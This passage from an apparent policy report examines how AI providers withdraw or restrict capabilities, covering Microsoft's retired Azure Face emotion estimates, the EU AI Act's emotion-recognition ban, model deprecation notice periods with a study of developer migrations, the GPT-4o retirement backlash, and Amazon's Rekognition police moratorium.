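McStay also pointed out that the promise covered only Azure Face. For its other products, Microsoft undertook only to "carefully analyze" systems that claim to infer emotion. McStay would have preferred Microsoft to halt every system that processes data about emotion. Microsoft's *Transparency note for Azure Video Indexer* still lists emotion detection as a feature of that product, which extracts information from recordings. It describes the feature as text-based, so the objections about faces don't apply directly, but the objection that there is no agreement about what emotions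 are presumably does.

### The exception for Seeing AI

Microsoft's customers lost access to the estimates, but the company kept the retired models for its own use in "controlled accessibility scenarios". In the announcement, it gave the example of Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that describes the world aloud to blind people.

There is a reasonable argument for treating the app differently. Seeing AI gives a blind person something like what a sighted person gets from seeing a smile, and the user can decide what to make of it and correct a wrong impression as the conversation goes on. An applicant screened out by software has no such opportunity. Microsoft also designs Seeing AI and controls what the app does with an estimate, but it has little idea what API customers do with one.

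The scientific objection still applies, however. If a face is poor evidence of a feeling, it is poor evidence for a blind user too, and the person in front of the camera may not have agreed to any analysis. The exception is easier to defend for detecting a smile, which is visible, than for inferring an emotion.

Microsoft still had the models, so it could reopen access without building anything, and it has since partly done so. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data* now lists only emotion and gender as retired. The other five estimates are "limited", and a customer with a "responsible use case" can request them by emailing the Azure Face team. Microsoft's software library for developers still has fields for age, smile and facial hair.

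The new division is easier to justify than the old one. Four of the five reopened estimates describe what is visible in the picture, and the fifth, age, at least has a right answer that someone could check. But a developer who removed an age estimate in 2023 because Microsoft had announced its permanent retirement might reasonably feel misled. Outsiders also cannot check how many customers have since regained access to any of the estimates, or for what purpose.

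### Getting approval for face recognition

An applicant for face recognition fills in a form, chooses a use from a list and accepts Microsoft's terms. Under its Limited Access policy, Microsoft requires a work email address and rejects forms sent from personal ones. A review normally takes five to ten business days. According to Microsoft's registration rules for Azure Face, the company decides at its "sole discretion", and approval covers only the chosen use. Microsoft may later ask the customer to reconfirm the details.

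Microsoft's transparency note for the service lists specific permitted uses. A business may use it to verify someone's identity, let staff through a door, personalize a shared device with the user's consent, look for duplicate or blocked accounts, or find a face in a media archive. Public bodies may also use it for other purposes, including searching for missing people and responding to emergencies that threaten someone's life. Within legal limits, they may use it to help prosecute or defend a suspect already in custody, but police departments in the United States can't use the service at all.

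Only "managed" customers and partners, meaning those who work directly with a Microsoft account team, are eligible, and the company says it can't currently accept requests to become one. This requirement excludes most people, regardless of how they would use the technology. Microsoft probably knows more about managed customers and is more likely to notice when one has misdescribed its product. But account teams presumably go to customers who spend a lot, so the rule favors large customers at least as much as well-behaved ones. For example, a large employer that wants to scan every worker's face at the gate can qualify, but a student who wants to sort family photographs can't.

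In April 2023, two months before the deadline, Microsoft began letting software vendors issue tokens that unlock gated features for their own clients, who then skip the formal approval process. This helps small companies that would never qualify by themselves. It also makes Microsoft depend on the vendor to know what each client is doing, which weakens the main argument for admitting only customers it deals with directly.

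Microsoft can easily enforce the restriction because it hosts Azure Face. When the service detects a face, it can attach a face ID, a temporary label that the developer passes on to the identification or verification step. Microsoft withholds this label from unapproved customers. They can still find where a face is in a picture, but they have nothing to submit for comparison. This almost completely prevents them from using the service to identify or verify people. It doesn't prevent approved customers from using face recognition for purposes they didn't declare, so Microsoft relies on its terms, its reviews and reports of abuse to address that.

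### What developers ran into

Posts on Microsoft's support forum, collected in *189 questions with Azure Face tags*, show how the policy affected some developers and customers. In November 2024, a developer wrote that a company already using Azure Face had applied to continue and Microsoft had refused. Another had won approval the year before, but the service suddenly began rejecting the app's requests. In April 2025, a Microsoft partner asked what to do for a customer whose application had failed because Microsoft classed the customer as unmanaged. An individual developer had a similar problem that spring, and in August someone else wrote that they had been waiting a very long time for an answer.

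Approval didn't always bring access. In *Azure Cognitive Services Facial Recognition Limited Access Review Approved*, Cho described receiving a welcome email but finding the service still locked, then getting no reply for months. An engineer eventually found that the registration contained the wrong identification number.

People post on a support forum when something has gone wrong, so these cases don't show how often Microsoft refused applicants or lost track of them. They do show that gating a feature creates ongoing work that the announcement didn't mention. Staff have to read applications, answer appeals and fix mistakes for as long as the gate exists, whereas a retired feature only has to be switched off once.

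Some of the confusion came from Microsoft's documentation. In *Azure Face API*, Lau (2023) complained that one article required registration only for identification and verification, while another restricted the whole service to managed customers. Microsoft's transparency note for the service still contains both statements. In September 2024, fifteen months after the shutdown, a developer working from Microsoft's old training code also got an error when asking the service whether a person looked happy or angry.

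Cloudinary, which offered Azure's face detection to its customers as an add-on, warned in its documentation that seven attributes would be removed on June 30, 2023, but still advertised gender and age detection in the paragraph above the warning.

### Where customers could go instead

Customers who lost Microsoft's emotion estimates could try other suppliers. At the time of Microsoft's announcement, Amazon's Rekognition returned a list of likely emotions for each face, and Google's Cloud Vision rated faces for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The value of s in the formula for harm averted could therefore have been high from the first day.

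It may have been lower than for hacking tools, though. A criminal who wants to break into a bank has a strong reason to find another model, but a company that had added a mood score to its advertising software might have dropped the score, particularly after Microsoft had publicly called the science doubtful. Microsoft's announcement, customer notice and access policy don't give the number of customers who used the estimates, the number who moved to another supplier or the number of applications Microsoft refused. Without these figures, nobody can calculate s or how much discrimination the withdrawal prevented.

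General multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, have since become another substitute. Their makers don't sell them as emotion detectors, but a user can show one a face and ask what emotion it expresses. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 such models on 11,072 photographs from four standard collections, asking them to choose an emotion from a list. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% to 14.3% of the time.

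| Model | Answers that matched the label | Open-weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.6% | No |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 61.2% | Yes |
| InternVL3-8B | 60.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% | No |
| GPT-5 | 23.2% | No |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | No |

The labels record what human annotators thought a face expressed, so the test can't show whether a model can detect what anyone felt. It does show that these models can do roughly what Microsoft's withdrawn feature did, with the same scientific weakness. They were good at recognizing happiness and almost useless at recognizing contempt. InternVL3-8B is small enough to run on a single good graphics card, so no provider can withdraw this capability. Zhang and colleagues then trained their own small model, which outperformed all 20, and published the code and training data.

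Zhang and colleagues attribute the OpenAI models' scores to blurry photographs, for which both models tended to answer "neutral". But GPT-4o scored only 1.4 out of 100 on happy faces, while more than half of the models scored above 80 on the same pictures. Difficulty with blurry photographs alone seems unlikely to produce such a gap. OpenAI may have trained its models to avoid judging faces, or something may have gone wrong in the test.

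If OpenAI did train GPT-4o to be cautious, the model was not consistently so. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o chose between faces designed to look more or less competent and picked the one researchers expected in 88% of 600 trials. In a similar test of trustworthiness, it did so in 73%. Judging character from a face is even less justified than judging emotion, and Azure Face never offered it as an attribute. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* tested Google's Gemini models using acted performances and multiple-choice answers, so its results may not apply to everyday behavior. Still, withdrawing an estimate based on faces would not prevent models from inferring emotion from gestures or voice.

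Microsoft faced the same problem in its own products. It could delete the "emotion" setting from Azure Face, but a general model has no such setting, because its ability to infer things about a face comes with its ability to understand pictures. In Content Understanding, a service that uses OpenAI's models to extract information from images and video, Microsoft therefore blurred faces before the model processed them. According to Microsoft's 2025 transparency note for the service, inferring emotion from faces "won't work" as a result. But blurring hides only the face, so Microsoft acknowledges in the same note that a model may still name a famous athlete from a team shirt and number. A slumped posture would presumably remain visible too.

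Customers can now ask Microsoft to turn off face blurring. According to Microsoft's image analysis documentation, approved customers can get a description of a person's facial hair, a field for whether the person is smiling or frowning, and the names of celebrities. Microsoft had retired the first two capabilities and restricted access to the third in 2022. These fields don't include emotions, but customers can define their own, so one with access to unblurred faces could try asking for a person's mood. The only safeguards would be Microsoft's terms and any refusal by the model.

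General models are a weaker substitute for the face recognition that Microsoft restricted. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) found in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* that open models lag behind specialized systems on tasks that demand high precision. But a determined user can easily turn to free specialized programs for matching faces, which were available well before 2022. A company that wants a supported service with checks against fake faces has more reason to apply to Microsoft, which has continued to improve Azure Face. In 2026 Microsoft recommended Azure Face to customers of another of its image services, which it plans to shut down in 2028.

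### The EU's ban at work and in education

Unlike Microsoft's decision, the EU's AI Act applies to other suppliers too. Since February 2, 2025, it has prohibited anyone from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble cites much the same scientific reasons as Microsoft did, including limited reliability and poor generalization across cultures and situations. When McStay wrote in 2022, early drafts of the Act classed these uses as high-risk but did not forbid them.

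Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion estimates applied only to Azure Face, but it covered almost every purpose, including advertising and entertainment. The EU bans emotion inference only in workplaces and schools, where an employer or teacher has power over the person on camera. The ban binds every supplier and user in those settings, so an employer in France can't avoid it by switching from Microsoft to Amazon or downloading an open-weight model.

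The Act also distinguishes expressions from emotions. Software that detects a smile or a frown falls outside its definition of emotion recognition unless someone uses the result to infer a feeling. Microsoft's field for smiling and frowning therefore seems to be permitted, unless a customer treats a frown as a sign of a bad attitude. The definition also covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the ban doesn't apply to a program that looks for anger in the wording of an employee's emails.

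Enforcement is harder for the EU than it was for Microsoft. Microsoft could reject every request that contained the word "emotion", and did so from a known date. A regulator first has to find out that an employer is inferring emotions. That is feasible when the employer has bought a product advertised for the purpose, but a manager who shows a chatbot a picture from a job interview and asks whether the candidate seems nervous leaves much less evidence.

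## Giving notice and moving developers to a replacement

Microsoft gave existing users of its face service about a year to adapt to the changes. Developers who build on large language models usually get two to six months, and they have to adapt more often. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) examined 141 dated versions of text models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral, and found that the median version stayed in service for 16 months. At that rate, a product that lasts five years has to change models three or four times, even if its developer always picks a brand-new one.

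### What the providers promise

OpenAI promises its longest notice for "generally available" models, meaning finished ones that it supports for ordinary business use. It promises much less for preview models, which providers release early for testing. Anthropic promises the same minimum notice for every publicly released model. Google doesn't promise a fixed period for finished models. According to Google Cloud's *Model versions*, it announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out.

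| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice for finished models | 6 months | 60 days | No fixed period |
| Notice for specialized variants | 3 months | 60 days | No fixed period |
| Notice for previews | As little as 2 weeks | No separate rule | 2 weeks, by Kim's account |
| Guaranteed minimum life | None | A year from release for recent models | An "earliest" retirement date for some models |

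Anthropic's one-year guarantee is most useful to developers who adopt a model at launch. For example, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's full name, and announced the retirement on June 5. A developer who chose the model in May could use it for about three months at most.

In the autumn of 2024, Anthropic still guaranteed at least six months' notice, except for the little-used Claude 1 models. It gave roughly six months for the retirements it announced in the first half of 2025. In August 2025, it gave users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 76 days, although it had sold the first version of that model while the six-month promise was in force. Most of its retirements since then have come with 60 to 62 days' notice. OpenAI's proposed cutoff would have given more time even to Cursor, a customer OpenAI wanted to drop.

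OpenAI's record isn't perfect either. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027, giving developers three months' notice rather than six. Its policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list of retirements gives no such reason for these models, and they don't resemble the specialized variants it gives as examples.

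Google's notice periods vary the most. In its changelog for the Gemini API, Google gave a little over three months' notice for the Gemini 2.0 Flash models, two months for its Imagen 4 image generators, 15 days for three video models and 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The same model can also have different shutdown dates in different Google services. The embeddings model text-embedding-004 stopped working on the Gemini API in January 2026, after six weeks' notice, while Google Cloud planned to keep it until April 2027.

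Sometimes Google replaces a model without notice but keeps requests working. On October 8, 2026, eight weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash's general release, Google deprecated it and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Products built on the old model were now running on one that their developers might never have tested.

Retirement dates can also change. In September 2026, Google postponed the retirement of an image model from October 2 to the following March, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The delay helped developers who had not started migrating more than those who had rushed to meet the original date.

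### Most developers move late

Kim studied how developers respond to the notice they get. Programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, save each change as a "commit" with a date and a short message. Kim searched messages from 2024 to September 2026 for the names of retired models alongside words such as "deprecated" and "migrate", and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects.

Kim then matched 5,139 of the commits to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each commit message had to name the retired model and include a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Kim also discarded changes that moved a project to the retired model instead of away from it, which were a third of the candidates. Of the matched commits, 3,933 concerned models that had already been shut down, so Kim could tell whether each change came before or after the shutdown.

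Two graduate researchers independently checked a sample of 300 commits, with 50 from before and 50 from after shutdown for each provider. They agreed closely on five of the six things they coded, with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and can't exceed 1, between 0.89 and 0.95. They judged only 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. Many of the others just updated a list of available models or mentioned a model's name in passing.

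These false matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so a simple count made developers seem to act earlier than they did. In the raw data, 72% of the commits came after shutdown. After correcting for the false matches, Kim estimated 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

Kim's abstract overstates the case by describing these late migrations as coming after the application had started failing. The two researchers classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a product in use. Another 45% were planned changes whose messages mentioned no breakage, and 14% were tidying. Some applications were probably idle, and some developers may have stopped using the old model in time but left its name in the code. Multiplying 82% by 40% suggests that about a third of all migrations were late repairs.

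A third is still a lot of broken software, and repairs were slow. Only 9% of the late changes came within a week of shutdown, and 55% came within three months. Popular projects were no more likely to change on time than obscure ones. Kim also found 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements. They were late just as often the second time, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

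GitHub is a partial record because most companies keep their code private, and it mixes hobby projects and demonstrations with commercial products. Kim could also find only changes whose commit messages named the old model, which excludes products that broke and whose owners gave up on them.

The developers in Kim's study are also the ones who stayed with an old model until its retirement was near or past. By then, most use has moved to other models. Zhang and colleagues tracked spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. When a provider issued its final retirement notice, the median model's share of spending had fallen to 2.5% of its peak. OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line, so they are probably quicker to leave than a bank or a hospital would be. Still, it seems that a notice period mostly protects a small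 group of developers who are slow to switch, and that a provider gives up little by keeping a model running for them.

### Whether longer notice helps

Kim concludes that the length of notice is the policy most clearly associated with whether applications break. The table shows the share of commits made after shutdown, uncorrected for false matches.

| Model or feature | Days of notice | Commits | Late |
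|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 218 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 92 | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 750 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 335 | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| DALL-E 2 and 3 | 179 | 37 | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| o1-mini | 182 | 29 | 79% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
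| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

The Assistants API is very different from the other retirements in the table, which show much less of a pattern. Of the pooled commits, about 85% were late when developers had around 60 days and about 80% were late when they had around 180.

Kim fitted a logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a late migration (the number of late migrations divided by the number of on-time ones) change with the length of notice. The slope per unit of the natural logarithm of the notice period is −1.52 on the raw data and −1.36 after correction for false matches. This means that each time the notice gets about 2.7 times longer, the odds of being late fall by roughly three quarters.

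Starting from Claude 3 Haiku, the slope gives a prediction for a year's notice:

1. At 60 days, 86% of migrations are late, so the odds are 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6.1.
2. A year is 6.08 times as long as 60 days, and the natural logarithm of 6.08 is 1.81.
3. Multiplying 1.81 by the two slopes gives −2.46 and −2.74. The odds therefore shrink to 8.6% or 6.4% of their old value, which is about 0.53 or 0.40.
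4. Converted back into shares, these odds mean that 35% or 28% of migrations would be late.

The observed figure for the Assistants API is 13% or 14%, depending on which part of Kim's paper one uses. The same calculation predicts that 54% to 58% of migrations would be late at six months' notice, well below the 80% in the data. So the fitted curve overestimates late migrations at a year's notice and underestimates them at six months'.

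The regression can't establish that longer notice causes developers to move on time. Its slope looks precise because it comes from a large number of commits, but every commit about the same retirement has the same notice period, so the sample size that matters here is the number of retirements. Kim had 13. The correlation between notice and lateness across them was −0.53, with a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without the Assistants API and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose notice was a provisional date, the correlation across the other 11 in the table is only about −0.3.

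The retirements also differ in ways other than notice. All the notices shorter than five months in the table came from Anthropic and all the longer ones from OpenAI, so any other difference between the two companies or their customers would look like an effect of notice. The Assistants API isn't a model, and leaving it meant rewriting part of a product instead of changing a model name. Kim acknowledges that this may have led developers to plan ahead.

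The Assistants API also looks better than it should because Kim's data end in September 2026, only about a month after OpenAI shut it down on August 26. For retirements in general, Kim found that 27% of late changes arrive within a month. If the same holds here, the final share of late migrations will be closer to 37% than 14%, which would still be much lower than for any other retirement in the table.

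Google's postponement of the Gemini 2.0 Flash shutdown came closest to an experiment on how developers respond to shutdown dates. Kim reports that in early March 2026, Google moved the date from March 31 to June 1. Developers hardly reacted to either date, and commits moving projects off the model continued at 23 to 29 a week from February to July. After three of Anthropic's retirements, by contrast, the number of fixes jumped to 25 times its earlier level within a week. Developers may pay less attention to a date they expect to move, or Google may have shut the model down gradually, but Kim couldn't tell which.

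A firm year of notice probably helps, but these data give little reason to think that six months' notice gets many more developers to move on time than two months' notice. Six months may still reduce the damage. The two researchers found signs of breakage in 63% of late migrations from Anthropic's models and only 19% of those from OpenAI's. Perhaps many of OpenAI's customers had dealt with the problem by the deadline and cleaned up their code afterwards.

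### What breaks and what it takes to fix it

In the simplest kind of breakage Kim found, the provider returns an error and the feature stops working, so somebody is likely to notice.

Silent failures are worse than visible ones. Programmers often write code that catches errors and hides them from users, and in about 8% of genuine migrations this code had hidden the retirement. One dog identification app answered "Golden Retriever" every time, and another project's analysis feature had failed unnoticed for weeks.

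The third kind affects developers who do change the model's name but whose replacement model rejects one of their settings, such as temperature. Some developers had deliberately chosen a dated version of a model so that its behavior would stay the same, and that choice caused an outage when the provider retired the version. Such cases made up only 6 of the 118 migrations on which both researchers agreed.

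The amount of new code depends on what the developer has built. The table gives medians.

| Type of application | Migrations | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends prompts to a model | 3,056 | 2 | 6 |
| Agent that uses tools | 506 | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up information in a document store | 307 | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuned applications need the most work because the developer has to repeat the extra training on the new model. The figure of 693 lines comes from only 62 migrations. Among those that the two researchers had confirmed as genuine, the three more complicated types needed 224 to 411 lines.

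A coding agent can now make the six-line change, but the line count doesn't include the work of testing. A prompt that worked well on one model may work worse on the next, and the developer won't know without comparing the two models' answers. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models before they switch. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned any evaluation, so many developers may have saved time by not checking whether the new model was worse.

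Developers can prepare by putting a layer of software between their product and the model, so they can change models in one place. Only 3% of the migrations were in projects that had done so. These projects needed smaller changes than those that added a layer during the migration, but 70% were still late.

Developers rarely move to a competitor when a model is retired. Among the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% switched to a different provider and 16% added a second provider while keeping the first. Developers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave than the rest. Kim takes this as an argument for longer notice, since a provider would lose few customers by giving it. The finding also means that a provider loses few customers by giving short notice, so competition is unlikely to lengthen it.

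Zhang and colleagues found that, on OpenRouter, about four fifths of the share a leading model lost in its first year went to newer models from rival companies. Developers who want to change providers tend to do so when a better model comes out. Those still using the old model when it retires mostly move to the replacement its maker recommends.

### GPT-4o and the people attached to it

Notice policies for APIs don't cover people who use a model through the provider's own app. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint in a question-and-answer session with OpenAI's staff.

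OpenAI soon gave the model back to paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured users that they would get plenty of notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model.

OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move their work and liked the model's warmth, and that newer models now offered similar qualities. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The share among people who could choose it was higher if OpenAI counted free users, who no longer had the option.

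Users who opposed the model's retirement organized under the hashtag #keep4o. Their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust" and complained of broken promises about notice.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) draws on 61,846 public X posts with the hashtag, dated August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts and were in 38 languages. Wu left out replies and reposts, then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts by theme, stated reason for keeping GPT-4o, and demand. About 93% had enough content to sort.

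Of those, 22,879 gave an explicit reason, and a post could count under two headings. The most common reason was trust in the model or a relationship with it, at 37%. Another 31% mentioned the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29% mentioned users' rights, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equal alternative. Personalized help or a history of working with the model appeared in 11%.

In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted the model kept or restored. They asked for a fairer transition, which included longer notice, more time to migrate and better replacements, in just 12%. About 1% of the posts contained a request for compensation or another specific remedy. A developer can use extra months to rewrite a product, but a person who is attached to a model can only wait. By giving longer notice,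 OpenAI would have kept Altman's promise but not satisfied most of these users.

Wu's sample shows what committed campaigners wrote, and is weak evidence about GPT-4o's users in general. The average account posted almost ten times, and people who were content to move on had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu had also only partly checked GPT-4o mini's sorting of the posts. Five models and one human researcher judged the reasons in 200 posts, and agreement between the human and the majority of the models was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.52 to 0.80 for the main categories. Wu hadn't yet run the same tests on the themes or demands, so small differences between those percentages shouldn't be given much weight.

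OpenAI gave its business customers more time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, companies and universities could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose. Developers can use GPT-4o through the API until January 2027, but the API model is not quite the one that ChatGPT's users lost. Wu notes that in February 2026 OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT, and that it never offered a permanent copy.

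### Codex and reproducible research

Scientists need old models for a different reason, to repeat experiments. OpenAI's Codex was an early model for writing code and shares only its name with the coding agent OpenAI sells today. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI told users that it would shut the model down three days later. Many researchers had built experiments on Codex, and after they protested, OpenAI let them keep using it through a program for researchers.

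Three days' notice was far too short even to finish experiments already under way. But longer notice wouldn't have solved the problem of checking results, because a reader may want to check one years after publication, when the original model may be gone. If a newer model gives different answers, the reader can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the change of model caused the difference.

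Anthropic says one downside of retiring its models is that researchers can no longer use them for ongoing and comparative studies, and it says it hopes to make past models available again at some point. Wu's study will soon be affected by the same problem, because GPT-4o mini, which sorted the 61,846 posts, is due to leave OpenAI's API on January 14, 2027. Researchers could avoid this by using open-weight models, unless they want to study the hosted model itself.

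### When the capability is dangerous

A long notice period protects developers because the model keeps working in the meantime, but if the provider is withdrawing a dangerous capability, criminals can also keep using it until the period ends.

In the invented example of a hacking model from the discussion of harm averted, shutting the model down averts $20 million of damage a year, or about $1.7 million a month, if half the harm would move elsewhere. Each month of notice gives up that benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it saves honest customers more than $1.7 million in disruption. If 90% of the harm would move elsewhere, a month of notice gives up only about $330,000. Good substitutes therefore strengthen the case for a long notice period but weaken the case for withdrawing the model at all. The real cost of delay may be higher, since criminals would learn from the announcement how long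 they have left.

OpenAI's policy handles the conflict with an exception for safety and compliance. Anthropic states no such exception to its promise of 60 days' notice, but that promise covers retirements rather than suspensions, and the company suspended two models without notice in June 2026. Such an exception is necessary, but it lets the provider decide when its own promise applies. OpenAI could make its exception more credible by stating each time whether it had used the exception, which would also clarify why GPT-4o got three months' notice.

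Providers can close a capability in stages instead of cutting everyone off on the same date, so that the customers with the most to lose get the most time. OpenAI did this with self-service fine-tuning in 2026. In May it stopped new training by organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it extended this to organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can train new models until January 6, 2027, and can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

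For a dangerous capability, a provider could follow the same order but move much faster, closing it to new and unknown customers on the first day and giving established ones a few weeks. This would stop people who open an account after reading about the danger, but not a criminal who already has one, unless the provider also checks what its remaining customers are doing.

Closing a model to new users can cause problems if the provider doesn't explain the restriction. Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but insisted that the models weren't deprecated. On Google's forum, c-endo, in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"*, asked what made someone a new user and pointed out that the restriction began before the published shutdown date. Google Cloud has a clearer rule, which blocks new access one month before a model retires. Anthropic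 also used to close deprecated models to new customers, but it now defines them only as models it no longer recommends.

Better warnings would make a short notice period less harmful. Providers mostly rely on email, and Kim points out that the account may belong to a contractor who has left. A warning inside the API's response reaches the software that is going to fail. Oracle, which resells models through its cloud, includes a line with the retirement date in every response from a deprecated model, according to its *Get notified about model retirement dates in OCI Generative AI* (2025). Google's software library for developers has a similar field for a retirement time and a message. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates through its API, but a developer's software has to request them.

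A warning of this sort helps only if the developer's software checks for it and alerts a person. A provider could also make the old model fail for about an hour a few weeks before the shutdown. Developers who had missed every email would then find out while they still had time to act, though the outage would disrupt their users. The outage would also expose some of the silent failures.

Automatic replacement is the fastest option that keeps products running. If a provider discovers that a model is dangerous, it can send all requests to a safer one within minutes, much as Google sent Gemini 3.7 Flash's traffic to its successor. Most simple products would keep working. Some would fail because the new model rejects their settings, and others would get worse without anyone noticing, which is a serious problem for software that summarizes medical records, for example. Agreeing on a fallback in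 advance, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, would limit these risks if developers could test it first.

Finally, a provider can grant temporary exemptions to customers who can't move in time, as OpenAI did for Custom GPTs and, eventually, for researchers using Codex. When the capability is dangerous, it makes sense to exempt customers the provider knows well and whose sudden loss of service would hurt other people, such as hospitals. Commercial exemptions don't necessarily go to those customers. OpenAI asks developers who want dedicated capacity after a shutdown to contact its sales team, so extra time is likely to go to companies that can pay for it, and a small developer with nobody free to handle the migration will probably have to meet the original date.

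## Cutting off particular customers

When a provider retires a model, every customer eventually loses it. Denying a capability to some customers while selling it to others takes more work, because the provider has to tell the two groups apart for as long as the ban lasts.

The provider first has to define what it forbids, by naming a company, describing a class of customer such as police departments, or describing a use such as criminal investigation. It then has to work out which accounts fit the definition. This is easy for a named company but harder for nationality, the test in the government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because nationality doesn't appear in an API request.

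To enforce a ban on a use, a provider also needs to know what customers do with the answers, and it can see very little of that through an API. The same two photographs of a man could come from a customer who wants to arrest him or one who wants to return him to his family. Microsoft asks customers who apply to use face recognition to state their purpose, but it relies heavily on their honesty.

Barred customers may also be able to reach the same model indirectly, by buying access from a reseller, using a product that another firm has built on it, or borrowing someone else's account.

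These conditions determine e, the share of harm the provider can stop. As an invented example, suppose a ban's definition covers 60% of the harm people do with a capability, the provider can find the accounts behind 80% of that harm, and a quarter of what it cuts off returns through indirect routes. Then e is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.36, before counting anyone who switches to another company's product. The provider writes the definition, and a narrow one reduces e just as poor detection does.

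### Amazon's moratorium on police use

Rekognition is Amazon's hosted service for analyzing images and video, including comparing faces. On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, notes that the company didn't explain the timing. Protests over the police killing of George Floyd had been going on for two weeks. Campaigners and investors had pressed Amazon for years. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji's research with revealing racial and gender bias in the software.

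Amazon hoped that a one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition "might give Congress enough time" to pass rules. Thorbecke (2020), in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*, reported that some advocacy groups called the pause a "public relations stunt".

Congress passed nothing, and in May 2021, about three weeks before the moratorium was due to expire, Amazon extended it indefinitely. Amazon had stated a purpose for the original moratorium, but it named no condition for lifting the extension. A spokesperson declined to give further detail, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

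Most people understood the ban to be broad. The ACLU (2021), an American civil liberties organization that had campaigned against Rekognition for more than two years, welcomed the extension as a halt to sales of face recognition to "law enforcement". The ban in Amazon's terms of service was much narrower. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compares the announcement with the terms, including archived copies.

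| | Announcement, June 10, 2020 | Terms of service and Amazon's 2024 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Police | Police departments |
| What | Amazon's facial recognition technology | Rekognition's face comparison feature |
| For what purpose | Any | Criminal investigations |
| Exceptions | Groups such as Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics | Identifying or finding missing persons |

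The limit to criminal investigations first appears in an archived copy from June 26, 2020. A copy from two days earlier doesn't mention the moratorium, so Amazon's first contractual version of the ban was already narrower than the one it had announced on June 10.

The exceptions also meant that some police officers could still benefit from Rekognition indirectly, because detectives use software made by Thorn and Marinus Analytics to look for trafficking victims. Amazon clearly intended this, and many critics of police face recognition might accept it. But if a detective with a legitimate reason to use the software also searches for an unrelated person, Amazon has to rely on the software company to notice.

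### The FBI's Project Tyr

In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in a list of AI uses published by the US Justice Department. The FBI was using the service in a project called Tyr. The entry described customizing Rekognition to review lawfully acquired images and videos and pick out nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". It didn't mention face recognition. Many details were still undecided, including where the training data would come from.

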